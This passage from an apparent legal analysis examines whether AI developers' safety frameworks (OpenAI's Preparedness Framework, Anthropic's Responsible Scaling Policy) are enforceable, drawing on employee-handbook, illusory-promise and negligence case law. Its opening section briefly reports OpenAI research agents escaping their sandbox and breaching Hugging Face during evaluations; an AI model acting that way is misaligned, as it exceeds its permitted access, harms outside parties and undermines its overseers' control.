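In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. It paused only some of its work. After the Hugging Face breach, it suspended some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On August 7, it paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold. Some Astra training and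 evaluation continued.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It released the model on September 3. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against misuse and misalignment.

Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends partly on when the pledge took effect. If the pledge applied only once OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, OpenAI could say that the necessary safeguards were already in place. But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk because it could not rule out that rating. Under the same practice, the pledge would have applied to Astra from August 7, when some development was still going on.

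The answer also depends on what OpenAI had to do before it could resume. Taken literally, the pledge only required OpenAI to specify its standards. The company listed stricter controls in the same post that announced its concerns about Astra, so on this reading any halt could have ended almost immediately. OpenAI's conduct suggests a more demanding reading, because it kept many workloads paused until they met the new standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. If that wording came from OpenAI, critics could cite it as evidence that listing standards was not enough, while OpenAI could use it to show that it understood "halt" to mean "slow down".

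OpenAI also announced in the August 18 post that it would revise the framework, although The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern* reported that the company had already rewritten it after the breach.

### What regulators did

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and no public penalty appears to have followed. Regulators responded much more forcefully to the Hugging Face breach. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to stop similar tests until it could show it could run them responsibly. They also told the company to preserve its safety policies, records of staff concerns and other evidence, and warned that courts could impose sanctions if it did not.

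Alabama announced its subpoena three weeks later. OpenAI had until September 14 to comply, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's Attorney General also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In its November lawsuit, California blames the breach on a lack of safeguards, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports.

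SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and evaluate models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

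If California's lawsuit reaches discovery, the state could seek the agents' instructions, the Safety Advisory Group's records and evidence of any internal debate about whether the research model was Critical. A hospital suing over a different attack could use some of the same records if they become public, or request them in its own case.

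## What do employee handbook cases show about "no obligations" clauses?

A "no obligations" clause can stop a policy from becoming a contract, but it often fails if readers are unlikely to notice or understand it, or if the company later contradicts it. Employers have relied on such clauses in court for decades, mostly to argue that their employee handbooks were only guidance. Those cases are a good guide to whether an AI framework could be a contract, but not to negligence claims, which do not require one.

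### How handbooks became binding

Most American employment is "at will", meaning the employer can fire a worker for any lawful reason or none, and the worker can leave at any time. But many employers issued handbooks that described warnings and reviews before a dismissal. When employers skipped those steps and workers sued, courts at first tended to side with the employers.

The Michigan Supreme Court took a different view in *Toussaint v. Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Michigan* (1980). According to the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society, an interviewer told Charles Toussaint that he would have a job "as long as I did my job", and the company gave him a 260-page manual that included a policy of not dismissing people without cause. Blue Cross told him to resign in 1972. A jury awarded him $73,000, and the court upheld the award. It reasoned that published policies benefit an employer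 by making workers more loyal and cooperative. In the court's view, an employer that encourages workers to believe it applies those policies fairly and consistently creates a situation "instinct with an obligation", even if a worker does not know the policies' details.

In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), the Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result through ordinary contract law. The bank's president fired Richard Mettille, a loan officer, over serious errors the bank attributed to him in 57 loan files, without first giving him the reprimands described in the handbook. The president had written the handbook and testified that he never meant it to be part of anyone's contract. The court held that his private intention did not matter, because a contract depends on what people say and do. It reasoned that the bank had made an offer in the handbook and Mettille had accepted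 it by staying when he was free to leave. His continued work was the "consideration", the thing of value that contract law requires in exchange for a promise.

In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), a drug company argued that its personnel manual only expressed its "philosophy". The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this argument because workers would naturally regard an official policy manual as binding. It wrote that "when superiors tell you 'it's company policy,' they mean business." The court accepted that the company had almost always honored the manual, but still held that a jury could find it binding. It added that an employer could avoid this result by stating in a very prominent position that it "promises nothing" in the manual and can fire anyone with or without good cause.

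The New Jersey judges acknowledged that most decisions from other states still favored employers. Two years later, the Illinois Supreme Court said an "overwhelming majority" of courts had sided with employees, although courts in several states, including Indiana and Delaware, had refused to enforce handbooks.

### How clear the promise must be

The Illinois court made that count in *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth Hospital Center* (1987), in which it set out a three-part test for deciding whether a policy is a contract:

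1. The policy must contain a promise clear enough for an employee to reasonably believe that the employer is making an offer.
2. The employer must distribute the policy in such a way that the employee knows what is in it and reasonably believes it is an offer.
3. The employee must accept the offer by starting or continuing to work after learning of the policy.

Nora Duldulao, who trained staff at the hospital, easily met this test. The hospital dismissed her the same day it notified her, although its handbook required three warnings except for grave offenses. That exception did not make the promise too vague, because the hospital had listed examples of grave offenses, such as mistreating a patient.

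Washington gives employees a second type of claim. In *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper Co.* (1984), its Supreme Court held that an employer must keep "promises of specific treatment in specific situations" if they create an atmosphere of job security and induce an employee to stay. The court later treated this claim as separate from a traditional contract claim in *DePhillips v. Zolt Construction Co.* (1998).

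Whether a statement is a promise often depends on its wording. In *Swanson v. Liquid Air Corporation* (1992), the Washington Supreme Court contrasted a definite promise of a warning with the vague layoff policy in the earlier *Stewart v. Chevron*. Lexplug's case summary *Brown v. R.R. Donnelly & Sons Co* describes how an Illinois court rejected similarly vague language.

| Wording | Case | Clear enough to be a promise? |
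|---|---|---|
| "the following procedure will apply" | *Pine River* | Yes |
| Permanent employees "are never dismissed" without prior written warnings or a documented investigation | *Duldulao* | Yes |
| "at least one warning, shall be given" | *Swanson* | Yes, if it was part of the employment contract |
| Jobs in banking are "very stable" | *Pine River* | No |
| "consideration should be given" to certain factors in layoffs | *Stewart* | No |
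| "Company practice" is to base dismissals on verified facts | *Brown* | No |

By this measure, Anthropic's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is clear enough to be a promise, but xAI's statement that it "may" shut down a dangerous system is not.

A company can also keep some discretion without making its whole promise unenforceable. *Korslund v. DynCorp* (2005) concerned workers at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington who said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns. According to Quimbee's *Korslund v. DynCorp Tri-Cities Services*, the employers' handbook guaranteed that nobody would suffer retaliation for raising concerns, but left the employers discretion over how to discipline offenders. The Washington Supreme Court let the workers' claim proceed. The law firm Dorsey (2006) concluded that a company can create enforceable expectations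 by writing that it "will" do something. In *Doe*, by contrast, Wal-Mart's statement that it "will undertake" inspections gave factory workers no rights, partly because Wal-Mart had addressed it to suppliers.

### Prominence and plain wording

Wakefern Food Corporation fired Anthony Nicosia, who had worked there for more than 18 years, over his handling of thefts from its warehouse. The company did not follow the three-step warning procedure in its manual. It relied on a disclaimer in the manual's first paragraph, which described the terms as "not contractual" and "subject to change and interpretation at the sole discretion of the Company".

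In *Nicosia v. Wakefern Food Corp.* (1994), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that this disclaimer failed for two reasons. Wakefern had done nothing to make it stand out, such as using bold type, capitals or a border. The wording was also "confusing legalese", from which an ordinary worker would not have understood that Wakefern could ignore its own procedure and fire anyone without cause.

The court did reject Nicosia's argument that it should consider only the pages he had received, 11 pages on discipline from a 160-page manual. It held that an employee who relies on part of a manual must accept the rest, including any effective disclaimer. Someone suing over one section of an AI framework would probably face the same rule.

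The Wyoming Supreme Court rejected another first-page disclaimer in *McDonald v. Mobil Coal Producing, Inc.* (1991). Mobil had written in a welcome letter that its handbook was not "an employment contract". The disclaimer was in ordinary type. In the same paragraph, Mobil wrote that it intended to continue its policies and urged employees to keep the handbook for reference. The court held that the disclaimer was too inconspicuous to bind Craig McDonald and that its effect would have been unclear to someone without legal training.

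A detailed promise may bind an employer despite a familiar disclaimer. In *Hall v. City of Plainview* (2021), a former city employee in Minnesota claimed payment for about 45 weeks of unused time off. According to the law firm Ogletree, the state's court of appeals had ruled against him because the city's disclaimer closely resembled ones it had upheld before. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed 5–2. Taft's *When is Your Employee Handbook a Contract?* explains that the majority found the one-page policy on time off specific enough to bind the city, and the general disclaimers in the introduction too ambiguous to stop it from doing so. The majority called its decision "fact specific", so other courts may treat similar disclaimers differently.

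If an AI developer followed the advice in *Woolley*, it might print this in bold at the top of its framework: "We promise nothing in this document. We may release a model even if it fails every test described below." That disclaimer would probably be effective, at least against a contract claim, but it would embarrass a company that publishes its framework to reassure people. A vaguer sentence at the back, such as "This framework is not intended to create legal obligations", would be less embarrassing but would also protect the company less.

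### Statements and conduct that contradict the disclaimer

A clear disclaimer can lose its effect if the company later behaves as though its policy were binding. In *Swanson*, Liquid Air mailed a truck driver a benefits manual of about 200 pages. It had a disclaimer on page 6, which he said he never read. Managers later flew in from California and spent at least four hours discussing a four-page memorandum of working conditions with him and 12 other drivers. The memorandum included a promise of a warning before dismissal for most kinds of misconduct, which they also discussed. When the drivers considered joining a union, a manager told them they did not need one because the company would follow the memorandum.

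Liquid Air then fired the driver without a warning after a fight that lasted less than a minute. The company argued that the disclaimer covered all its policies, written or spoken. The court refused to let the company use the disclaimer as "an eternal escape hatch" while making whatever promises suited it, and sent the case to trial to decide whether the driver had reasonable notice of the disclaimer and whether the memorandum had replaced it.

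A disclaimer may not protect an employer even if the employee knew about it. In *Payne v. Sunnyside Community Hospital*, an employee admitted reading the hospital's disclaimers, but the hospital had described its disciplinary steps in mandatory language and instructed managers to follow them. A Washington appeals court held that this could be enough to negate the disclaimers, according to Lexplug's *Payne v. Sunnyside Community Hospital*.

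An AI developer could easily create a similar conflict. It needs staff to take the framework seriously, so it may train them to treat the thresholds as mandatory and discipline those who ignore them. Its sales staff may also tell worried customers that the company always follows its framework. If the developer then relied on a disclaimer, an employee or customer could use those statements to argue that it had intended to be bound.

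### California's approach

California law matters most for many AI developers, and California courts weigh a disclaimer alongside the other evidence. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court considered an engineering company's written policy that it could dismiss employees "at the option of Bechtel". John Guz had worked there since 1971 and lost his job when Bechtel eliminated his unit.

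The court held that a jury could find an implied contract between Guz and Bechtel, meaning one inferred from conduct and circumstances, based on specific provisions of Bechtel's personnel policies and despite its policy on dismissal. But no evidence suggested that Bechtel had limited its right to close a unit, so Guz could not challenge that decision. The court left open whether Bechtel had broken its policies on choosing whom to lay off. Similarly, proving that a developer had promised to test its models would not prove that it had promised to keep them safe.

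Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide for employers, quotes the court's statement that disclaimer language in a manual "does not necessarily mean an employee is employed at will". The guide also cites a later case in which the Salvation Army failed to overturn a verdict for an employee even though several of its handbooks described employment as at will. But under decisions that the court collected in *Guz*, an employee who has signed an express at-will agreement cannot overcome it by proving a contrary implied understanding.

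A disclaimer can hurt the company that wrote it. Seyfarth's 2023 edition describes a California employer whose handbook said it did not intend to create a contract. When the employer tried to enforce an arbitration clause in the same handbook, the court refused. Seyfarth's 2025 edition warns California employers that the sentence "this policy is not a contract" can have unintended consequences. An AI developer that used this sentence in its framework might have trouble enforcing any clause that protected the company, such as one requiring customers to accept the developer's interpretation.

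### An employee's claim

Suppose that the developer in the hospital example had also written in its framework, "We will not dismiss anyone for reporting a violation of this policy." An engineer reports that a model lacks the promised safeguards, and the developer fires her. She has a good argument under each part of the *Duldulao* test. The promise is definite and concerns her own treatment, the developer trained her on the framework, and she kept working afterwards. The disclaimer might well fail if it was in small type on the last page.

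She might not need a published promise. In New Jersey, *Geldreich v. American Cyanamid* held that an internal policy memorandum could bind a company despite a disclaimer. Managers' widespread awareness of the memorandum helped satisfy the requirement that the company have distributed it.

Her biggest obstacle in California would be any at-will agreement she signed when she joined. She might do better under SB 53, which protects some employees who work on serious safety risks from retaliation for reporting dangers or violations of the Act.

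She would have much more difficulty suing over the missing safeguards themselves. Developers' promises about testing and safeguards concern their models, and an employee would struggle to show that those promises were terms of her employment. In *Fitzgerald v. Norwest Corp* (Minnesota Court of Appeals, 1986), a bank had described its affirmative action program in its handbook. The trial court had found that the description only stated that the bank would obey the law, so an employee could not base a contract claim on it. A developer could make the same argument about a framework it published to comply with SB 53.

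Even if the engineer won her contract claim, the usual remedy would be lost pay. Mettille's jury awarded him $27,675. Her claim would be unlikely to force the developer to add a safeguard.

### A paying customer's claim

A business that pays for access to the model can try to adapt the *Duldulao* test by arguing that the developer made an offer in its framework, which the business accepted by buying or renewing its subscription. This might work if the developer had sent the business the framework during negotiations and pointed to a definite promise in it, such as monthly tests of the safeguards.

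But courts developed handbook law for employees like Woolley. He and most of his colleagues had no individual written contract, so the manual was the most reliable statement of their terms of employment. A business customer, by contrast, normally has a written contract with the developer, often with a clause stating that it is the entire agreement. In *St. Yves v. Mid State Bank* (1988), the Washington Supreme Court refused to let an employee use a personnel manual to contradict a written contract with such a clause. The court later rejected part of its reasoning in that case, but such a clause would still be a serious problem for the customer.

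Courts would also probably be less forgiving of a business customer that misunderstood a disclaimer. The New Jersey judges required plain language because many workers know little about contracts, but a company with its own lawyers could hardly claim that the words "not contractual" confused it. The customer would be much safer negotiating a term in its own contract that required the developer to follow the framework.

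### Promissory estoppel

If there is no contract, an employee or customer may still be able to use promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, a court can enforce a promise even if the person gave nothing in exchange, provided that the company should have expected the person to rely on the promise, the person did rely on it, and enforcement is necessary to avoid injustice. In 1990, the Wyoming Supreme Court rejected McDonald's contract claim but sent the case back to determine whether promissory estoppel applied. One dissenting judge saw no difference between calling a handbook a contract and enforcing it through promissory estoppel. When the court reconsidered the case in 1991, it held that the contract claim could proceed.

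Suppose a clinic chose the developer over a cheaper rival because the developer had promised in its framework to keep a human reviewer on duty at all times. If the developer secretly ended the reviews and the clinic suffered a loss that a reviewer would have prevented, the clinic could argue that it had relied on the promise. Loose wording would weaken this claim much as it would weaken a contract claim. Reasonable reliance is hard to show when the developer promised only "appropriate" review, or when the promise appears beside a prominent statement that the company promises nothing.

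### A stranger's claim

The hospital in the main example would fail the *Duldulao* test even if the framework had no disclaimer, because it had no dealings with the developer. Promissory estoppel would not help either, because the hospital did not rely on the framework.

The hospital can still sue for negligence. If Wal-Mart had printed "This manual is not a contract" in red capitals on every page of the manual in *Wright*, it would have had a stronger defense against an employee suing for breach of the manual, but not against Ruth Wright, who was a shopper suing for negligence.

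Even wording as weak as the layoff policy in *Stewart* could help the hospital prove what the developer knew, just as a published goal could. The handbook cases do not address whether a disclaimer could limit the developer's duty to strangers, which is a question of tort law.

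## What is a commitment worth if the developer may change or override it?

A commitment that a developer may change or override can still bind the developer in contract if something limits its freedom to do so, such as a notice period or a stated condition. Without such a limit, a customer has no promise to enforce. A negligence claim doesn't require a promise, so the hospital can use the framework as evidence in either case.

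### Illusory promises

Under section 2 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, people make a promise when they show an intention to act in a specified way and others can reasonably understand that as a commitment. An illusory promise has the form of a promise but leaves the speaker free not to perform. "We will filter requests for attack code unless we decide not to" is illusory because the developer would be complying with it whether or not it filtered the requests.

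Under section 77, if a company reserves a choice between several options, its promise generally counts as consideration only if each option would have counted on its own. A developer that promises a customer "monthly safeguard tests or a 10% refund" has therefore given consideration, but one that promises "monthly tests, or nothing if we prefer" has not, because doing nothing would not count on its own.

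A condition that the developer does not control causes no such problem. Suppose a developer promises to keep a filter until a rival releases an equally capable model without one. That could happen next month or never, but the developer has to keep the filter until it does.

### Rights to amend

Many decisions on this subject concern arbitration. A company wants to send a worker's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the worker argues that the company gave nothing in return for the worker's promise to arbitrate, because it could have cancelled its own promise at any time.

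United Healthcare had reserved "sole and absolute discretion" to change or revoke its arbitration agreement with an employee, Ronnie Cheek, at any time and without notice. In *Cheek v. United Healthcare* (2003), Judge Battaglia, writing for Maryland's highest court, held that this made the company's promise illusory, even though it had never used the right. In 2022, Judge Rushing reached the same result for a federal appeals court applying Maryland law, where the employer's right to amend or abolish the agreement appeared on the signature page. But a Maryland court upheld the agreement in *Holloman v. Circuit City Stores, Inc.* because the employer could change it only on a set date and after 30 days' written notice, and had to follow the existing terms until then.

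Courts applying Texas law require more than notice of a change. John Carey, a former sales representative at 24 Hour Fitness, sued the company for unpaid overtime on behalf of himself and other employees. He had signed a form agreeing to arbitrate disputes, in which the company also kept the "right to revise, delete, and add to the employee handbook". The company argued that it couldn't change the rules alone, since a change would bind employees only after they had received written notice and kept working. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness*, Judge Prado (2012) rejected this argument for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Nothing in the documents prevented the company from changing the rules for a dispute that had already begun, and the court took the lack of a restriction as permission to do so.

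Prado contrasted this with *In re Halliburton Co.*, in which the Texas Supreme Court enforced an arbitration program in 2002. Halliburton could also amend or end its program, but no amendment could affect a dispute Halliburton already knew about. It also had to give ten days' notice before ending the program, and disputes that had arisen by then would still go to arbitration. Midpage's case summary, *Nelson v. Watch House International*, describes the three-part test the Fifth Circuit later drew from such clauses: a change must apply only to the future, apply equally to both sides, and follow advance notice.

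A developer's right to ignore a policy can weaken a commitment as much as a right to rewrite it. Prado relied on a Texas case in which Weekley Homes had told employees that its handbook was not a promise to handle "any particular situation" as written. The state court concluded that the company could choose not to enforce any policy in the handbook, so its promise to arbitrate was illusory. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that reserved a general right to override its framework. Some states are less strict, and Prado acknowledged that notice alone may be enough in Louisiana.

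These companies wanted courts to treat their promises as binding, because otherwise they could not hold workers to the agreement. A developer defending against a contract claim would argue the opposite, that it was always free to drop the safeguard. That argument could undermine an arbitration clause the developer wanted to enforce, if the same right to amend covered that clause.

The analogy with a customer's contract is also imperfect. The Maryland court looked only at the arbitration agreement and ignored the job that came with it. A business that pays for access to a model gets something valuable even if the safety promise is empty, so it would lose the promise it cared about, but the rest of its contract would probably survive.

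Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company promises to publish the new version on or before the date it takes effect and to record what changed. This procedure prevents an executive from changing the policy secretly or alone, but it does not guarantee advance notice or protect anyone whose dispute began under the old version. If a contract incorporated the policy on these terms, a court following *Carey* might well find the policy's promises illusory. A customer could avoid this problem by negotiating a clause such as "We will give you 60 days' notice of any change, and no change will affect a claim that has already arisen."

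### Ending a standing policy

California law makes it easier for companies to end a policy, but it still sets some limits. In 1986, Pacific Bell told its managers that it would find them other management jobs if it eliminated theirs. It said it would keep this policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan. In October 1991, it announced that it would end the policy the following April, without claiming that such a change had occurred. Managers who kept working after the policy ended and later lost their jobs sued the company.

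The California Supreme Court ruled four to three for the company in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). It held that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. The majority reasoned that the original promise was not illusory, because the company had to honor the policy until it properly ended it. The dissenting judges objected that Pacific Bell had stated the only condition on which it could end the policy, and that the majority let it do so before that condition was met.

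If a customer complained that a developer had abandoned a safeguard, the developer would cite *Asmus*, because most frameworks have no end date and developers warn readers to expect changes. But the case would not help a developer that dropped the safeguard without notice, because Pacific Bell had kept its policy for about six years and gave roughly six months' notice before ending it.

### Good faith

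When a clause depends on one side's judgment, the duty of good faith often keeps it from being illusory. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a buyer agreed to purchase land for a shopping center if he could obtain leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and argued that the buyer had never committed to anything. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the buyer could refuse the land only if he was honestly dissatisfied with the leases.

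A court could use the same reasoning to enforce a promise to release a model only if the developer considers the risk acceptable. The developer's leaders would have to make that judgment honestly. They would break the promise if they approved the release without looking at the test results, or if they privately thought the risk was unacceptable. Even a bad mistake would usually not be a breach if it was honest.

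The duty of good faith has much less effect when a contract expressly lets a party do as it likes. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a music company had sold Warner the rights to recordings by the singer Tom Waits in return for payments that included royalties. The contract allowed Warner to market the recordings or to choose not to. Warner turned down a licensing deal, and a California appeals court refused to use good faith to restrict that choice. It reasoned that courts limit an express right in this way only when the contract would otherwise be illusory, and that this contract was not, because Warner had given other consideration, including a guaranteed payment. A customer who received access to a model would face the same difficulty if the contract expressly allowed the developer to waive its safeguards.

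The implied duty of good faith cannot impose obligations beyond the terms of the parties' agreement, as the California Supreme Court held in *Guz*. If a developer has said only that it "may" monitor accounts, a customer cannot use good faith to require it to monitor them. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it cannot invoke the duty at all.

### Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3

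Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy, effective May 2025, that "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that it had the required safeguards. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, but only ones that provided "the same level of assurance".

GovAI traces how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's framework became broader. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the U.S. government to regulate.

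This exception would probably not have made the commitment illusory, because it depended on what a rival did. The power to amend was more important, and Anthropic used it. On February 24, 2026, it published version 3.0, which took effect the same day. It dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally and recast some of its stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. If a customer's contract had included the old commitment, Anthropic could have argued under *Asmus* that it had kept the commitment for a reasonable time, nearly two and a half years. But it would have struggled to show that publishing the change on the day it took effect gave reasonable notice.

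Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one stopped while others with weak protections continued, they "would set the pace". Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", which suggests it might have had trouble relying on the old footnote.

In its announcement, Anthropic added three practical reasons:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either.
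- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND had described its top level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined its future safeguards so they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

GovAI's researchers first reacted badly to the change but later viewed it more favorably. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They also pointed out that existing safeguards stayed in place. From a contract lawyer's perspective, the new commitments are more modest but firmer. Anthropic now promises to maintain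 its current protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its rivals do, although it can still amend that promise.

Some readers complained that Anthropic had let the old pledge appear more binding than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get that impression, but notes that the company could always revise the policy. A contract claim would depend heavily on that power to revise, while a deception claim would depend more on the impression the pledge gave.

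### Commitments tied to competitors

Anthropic now makes three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
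| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does |
| It has "strong evidence" that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

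None of these commitments is obviously illusory. Anthropic judges the evidence, but in a contract it would have to do so honestly, as the buyer had to in *Mattei*. The conditions are narrow, though. If one competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, neither of the first two commitments applies, so Anthropic has not promised to delay anything. Commercial pressure to release a model would be strongest in that situation. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is not a promise to pause.

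Recent events show how hard these conditions are to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A plaintiff could argue that Anthropic had admitted in the filing that it would soon have a highly capable model. But the plaintiff would also need to prove what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and Anthropic did not say in the filing when the expected models would arrive.

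Anthropic delayed a model, although a month earlier Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the company's prospectus that it would not slow down without the rest of the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral".

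The delay probably creates no contractual duty to pause again. Since April, Anthropic has stated that it may pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so pausing is consistent with having no obligation to do so. But in a negligence case, a plaintiff could use the delay to show that it is practical for a leading developer to hold back a model for six weeks. That evidence would also be useful against Anthropic's competitors.

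OpenAI has reserved a right similar to the one in Anthropic's old footnote. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These limits make it hard to call OpenAI's commitments illusory. They also give a plaintiff specific conditions to check. For example, OpenAI could not rely on the clause if it weakened a safeguard without announcing it. OpenAI has since announced a revision of the framework, so a plaintiff would first have to establish whether the clause was still in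 force.

### Which version governs

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. A developer could easily replace its framework between a model's release and an attack. The relevant version is usually the one in force when the developer made the decision the plaintiff is challenging.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example promises in January that staff will review every account its monitoring system flags. It releases its model in March. In June, it publishes a new framework without that promise and stops the reviews. In September, its system flags the attackers' account, nobody reviews it, and the attack follows. The January version governs the decision to release the model, but the developer kept that version's promise until June. When the developer failed to review the account, the June version applied, so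 it broke no commitment then in force.

The hospital can still offer the January version as evidence that the developer knew about human review and could provide it, and ask why the developer stopped. The change might look sensible if the developer had found that reviewers never caught anything, but a jury could find the change itself negligent if the developer made it to save money while the number of alerts was rising.

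The answer also matters if the newer version is stricter. If the developer first promised human review in June but had not started it by September, the hospital could use that promise to show what the developer knew before the attack. Rule 407 would not exclude the promise, even though the developer made it after releasing the model, because it came before the injury.

Anthropic has judged its own compliance by the version of its safety policy in force at the time. When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the old policy's three-month deadline. The new policy allowed six months, but Anthropic still counted the delay as a failure to meet the old requirement, although it thought the delay posed minimal risk.

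A developer can also change a commitment just before it takes practical effect. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, in May 2025. That month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level. If such an insider later stole a model, Anthropic could correctly say that its policy had not promised protection against this. The victim would reply that Anthropic had considered the danger and chosen to exclude it, and the jury would have to decide whether its reasons were good enough.

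In a contract case, the effect of a change to the framework depends mostly on the contract's wording. The customer keeps the January promises if the contract refers to the framework "as of January 1", but accepts later versions if it refers to the framework "as updated from time to time". Even then, a court may refuse to apply a change to a claim that had already arisen, or may treat the promise as illusory if the developer could make such a change.

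SB 53 gives a developer up to 30 days after a material change to publish its new framework, but does not expressly say which version it must follow in the meantime. A developer might drop a safeguard on June 1, release a model on June 2 and publish the change on June 30. It would argue that it complied with the framework it had on June 2. The Attorney General would answer that it had to comply with the version still on its website. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the public could not otherwise know which commitments were in force.

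A plaintiff also has to identify which version of a framework was in force at the relevant time. Anthropic keeps old versions of its framework online with their effective dates, and for most of them it also publishes a marked-up copy showing the changes. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no date, so a plaintiff might need internal records to prove when a particular sentence applied.

### Reserved discretion in a negligence case

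Any duty the developer owes the hospital comes from negligence law, so the developer cannot cancel it by amending its own policy. The reasoning in *Wright* supports this, because if a company cannot raise the legal standard by writing strict rules for itself, reserving a right to ignore those rules should not lower it.

A judge could therefore admit a framework that gives the developer complete discretion, as long as the framework is relevant to something in dispute. But because the rule allowed an exception, the hospital would have to show that a reasonable developer would not have made it, rather than telling the jury that the developer broke its own rule.

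Suppose the developer adds an override to the measurable commitment described earlier, so that executives may release a model that scores below 95% if they consider the residual risk acceptable. The model scores 88%, and they release it. In a contract case, the developer might win by proving that its executives honestly thought the risk was acceptable. That would not be enough in a negligence case, where the jury would consider what the executives knew, whether they had asked why the model failed, and whether they could have released it only to trusted customers while engineers improved the safeguards. Evidence that the executives had acted carefully would help the developer much more than the override clause would. The developer could also face punitive damages if the evidence on these points was bad.

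The developer may rely on a clause about competitors and argue that it lowered its safeguards only because a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, so its own model added little risk. This argument could defeat causation if the evidence showed that the attackers would otherwise have used the rival's model and done the same damage. The hospital could respond that they chose the developer's model because it was cheaper or better at the task. The rival's conduct is weaker as evidence of reasonable care, because a whole industry can take too few precautions.

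## Can a policy say that it does not set the standard of care?

A developer's framework can say that it does not set the standard of care, but in most courts the clause would change little, because a company's own rules do not set the legal standard anyway and the company cannot stop a judge from admitting them as evidence. A clause is more useful if it explains why a particular commitment goes beyond ordinary care.

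### Clauses in police manuals and medical guidelines

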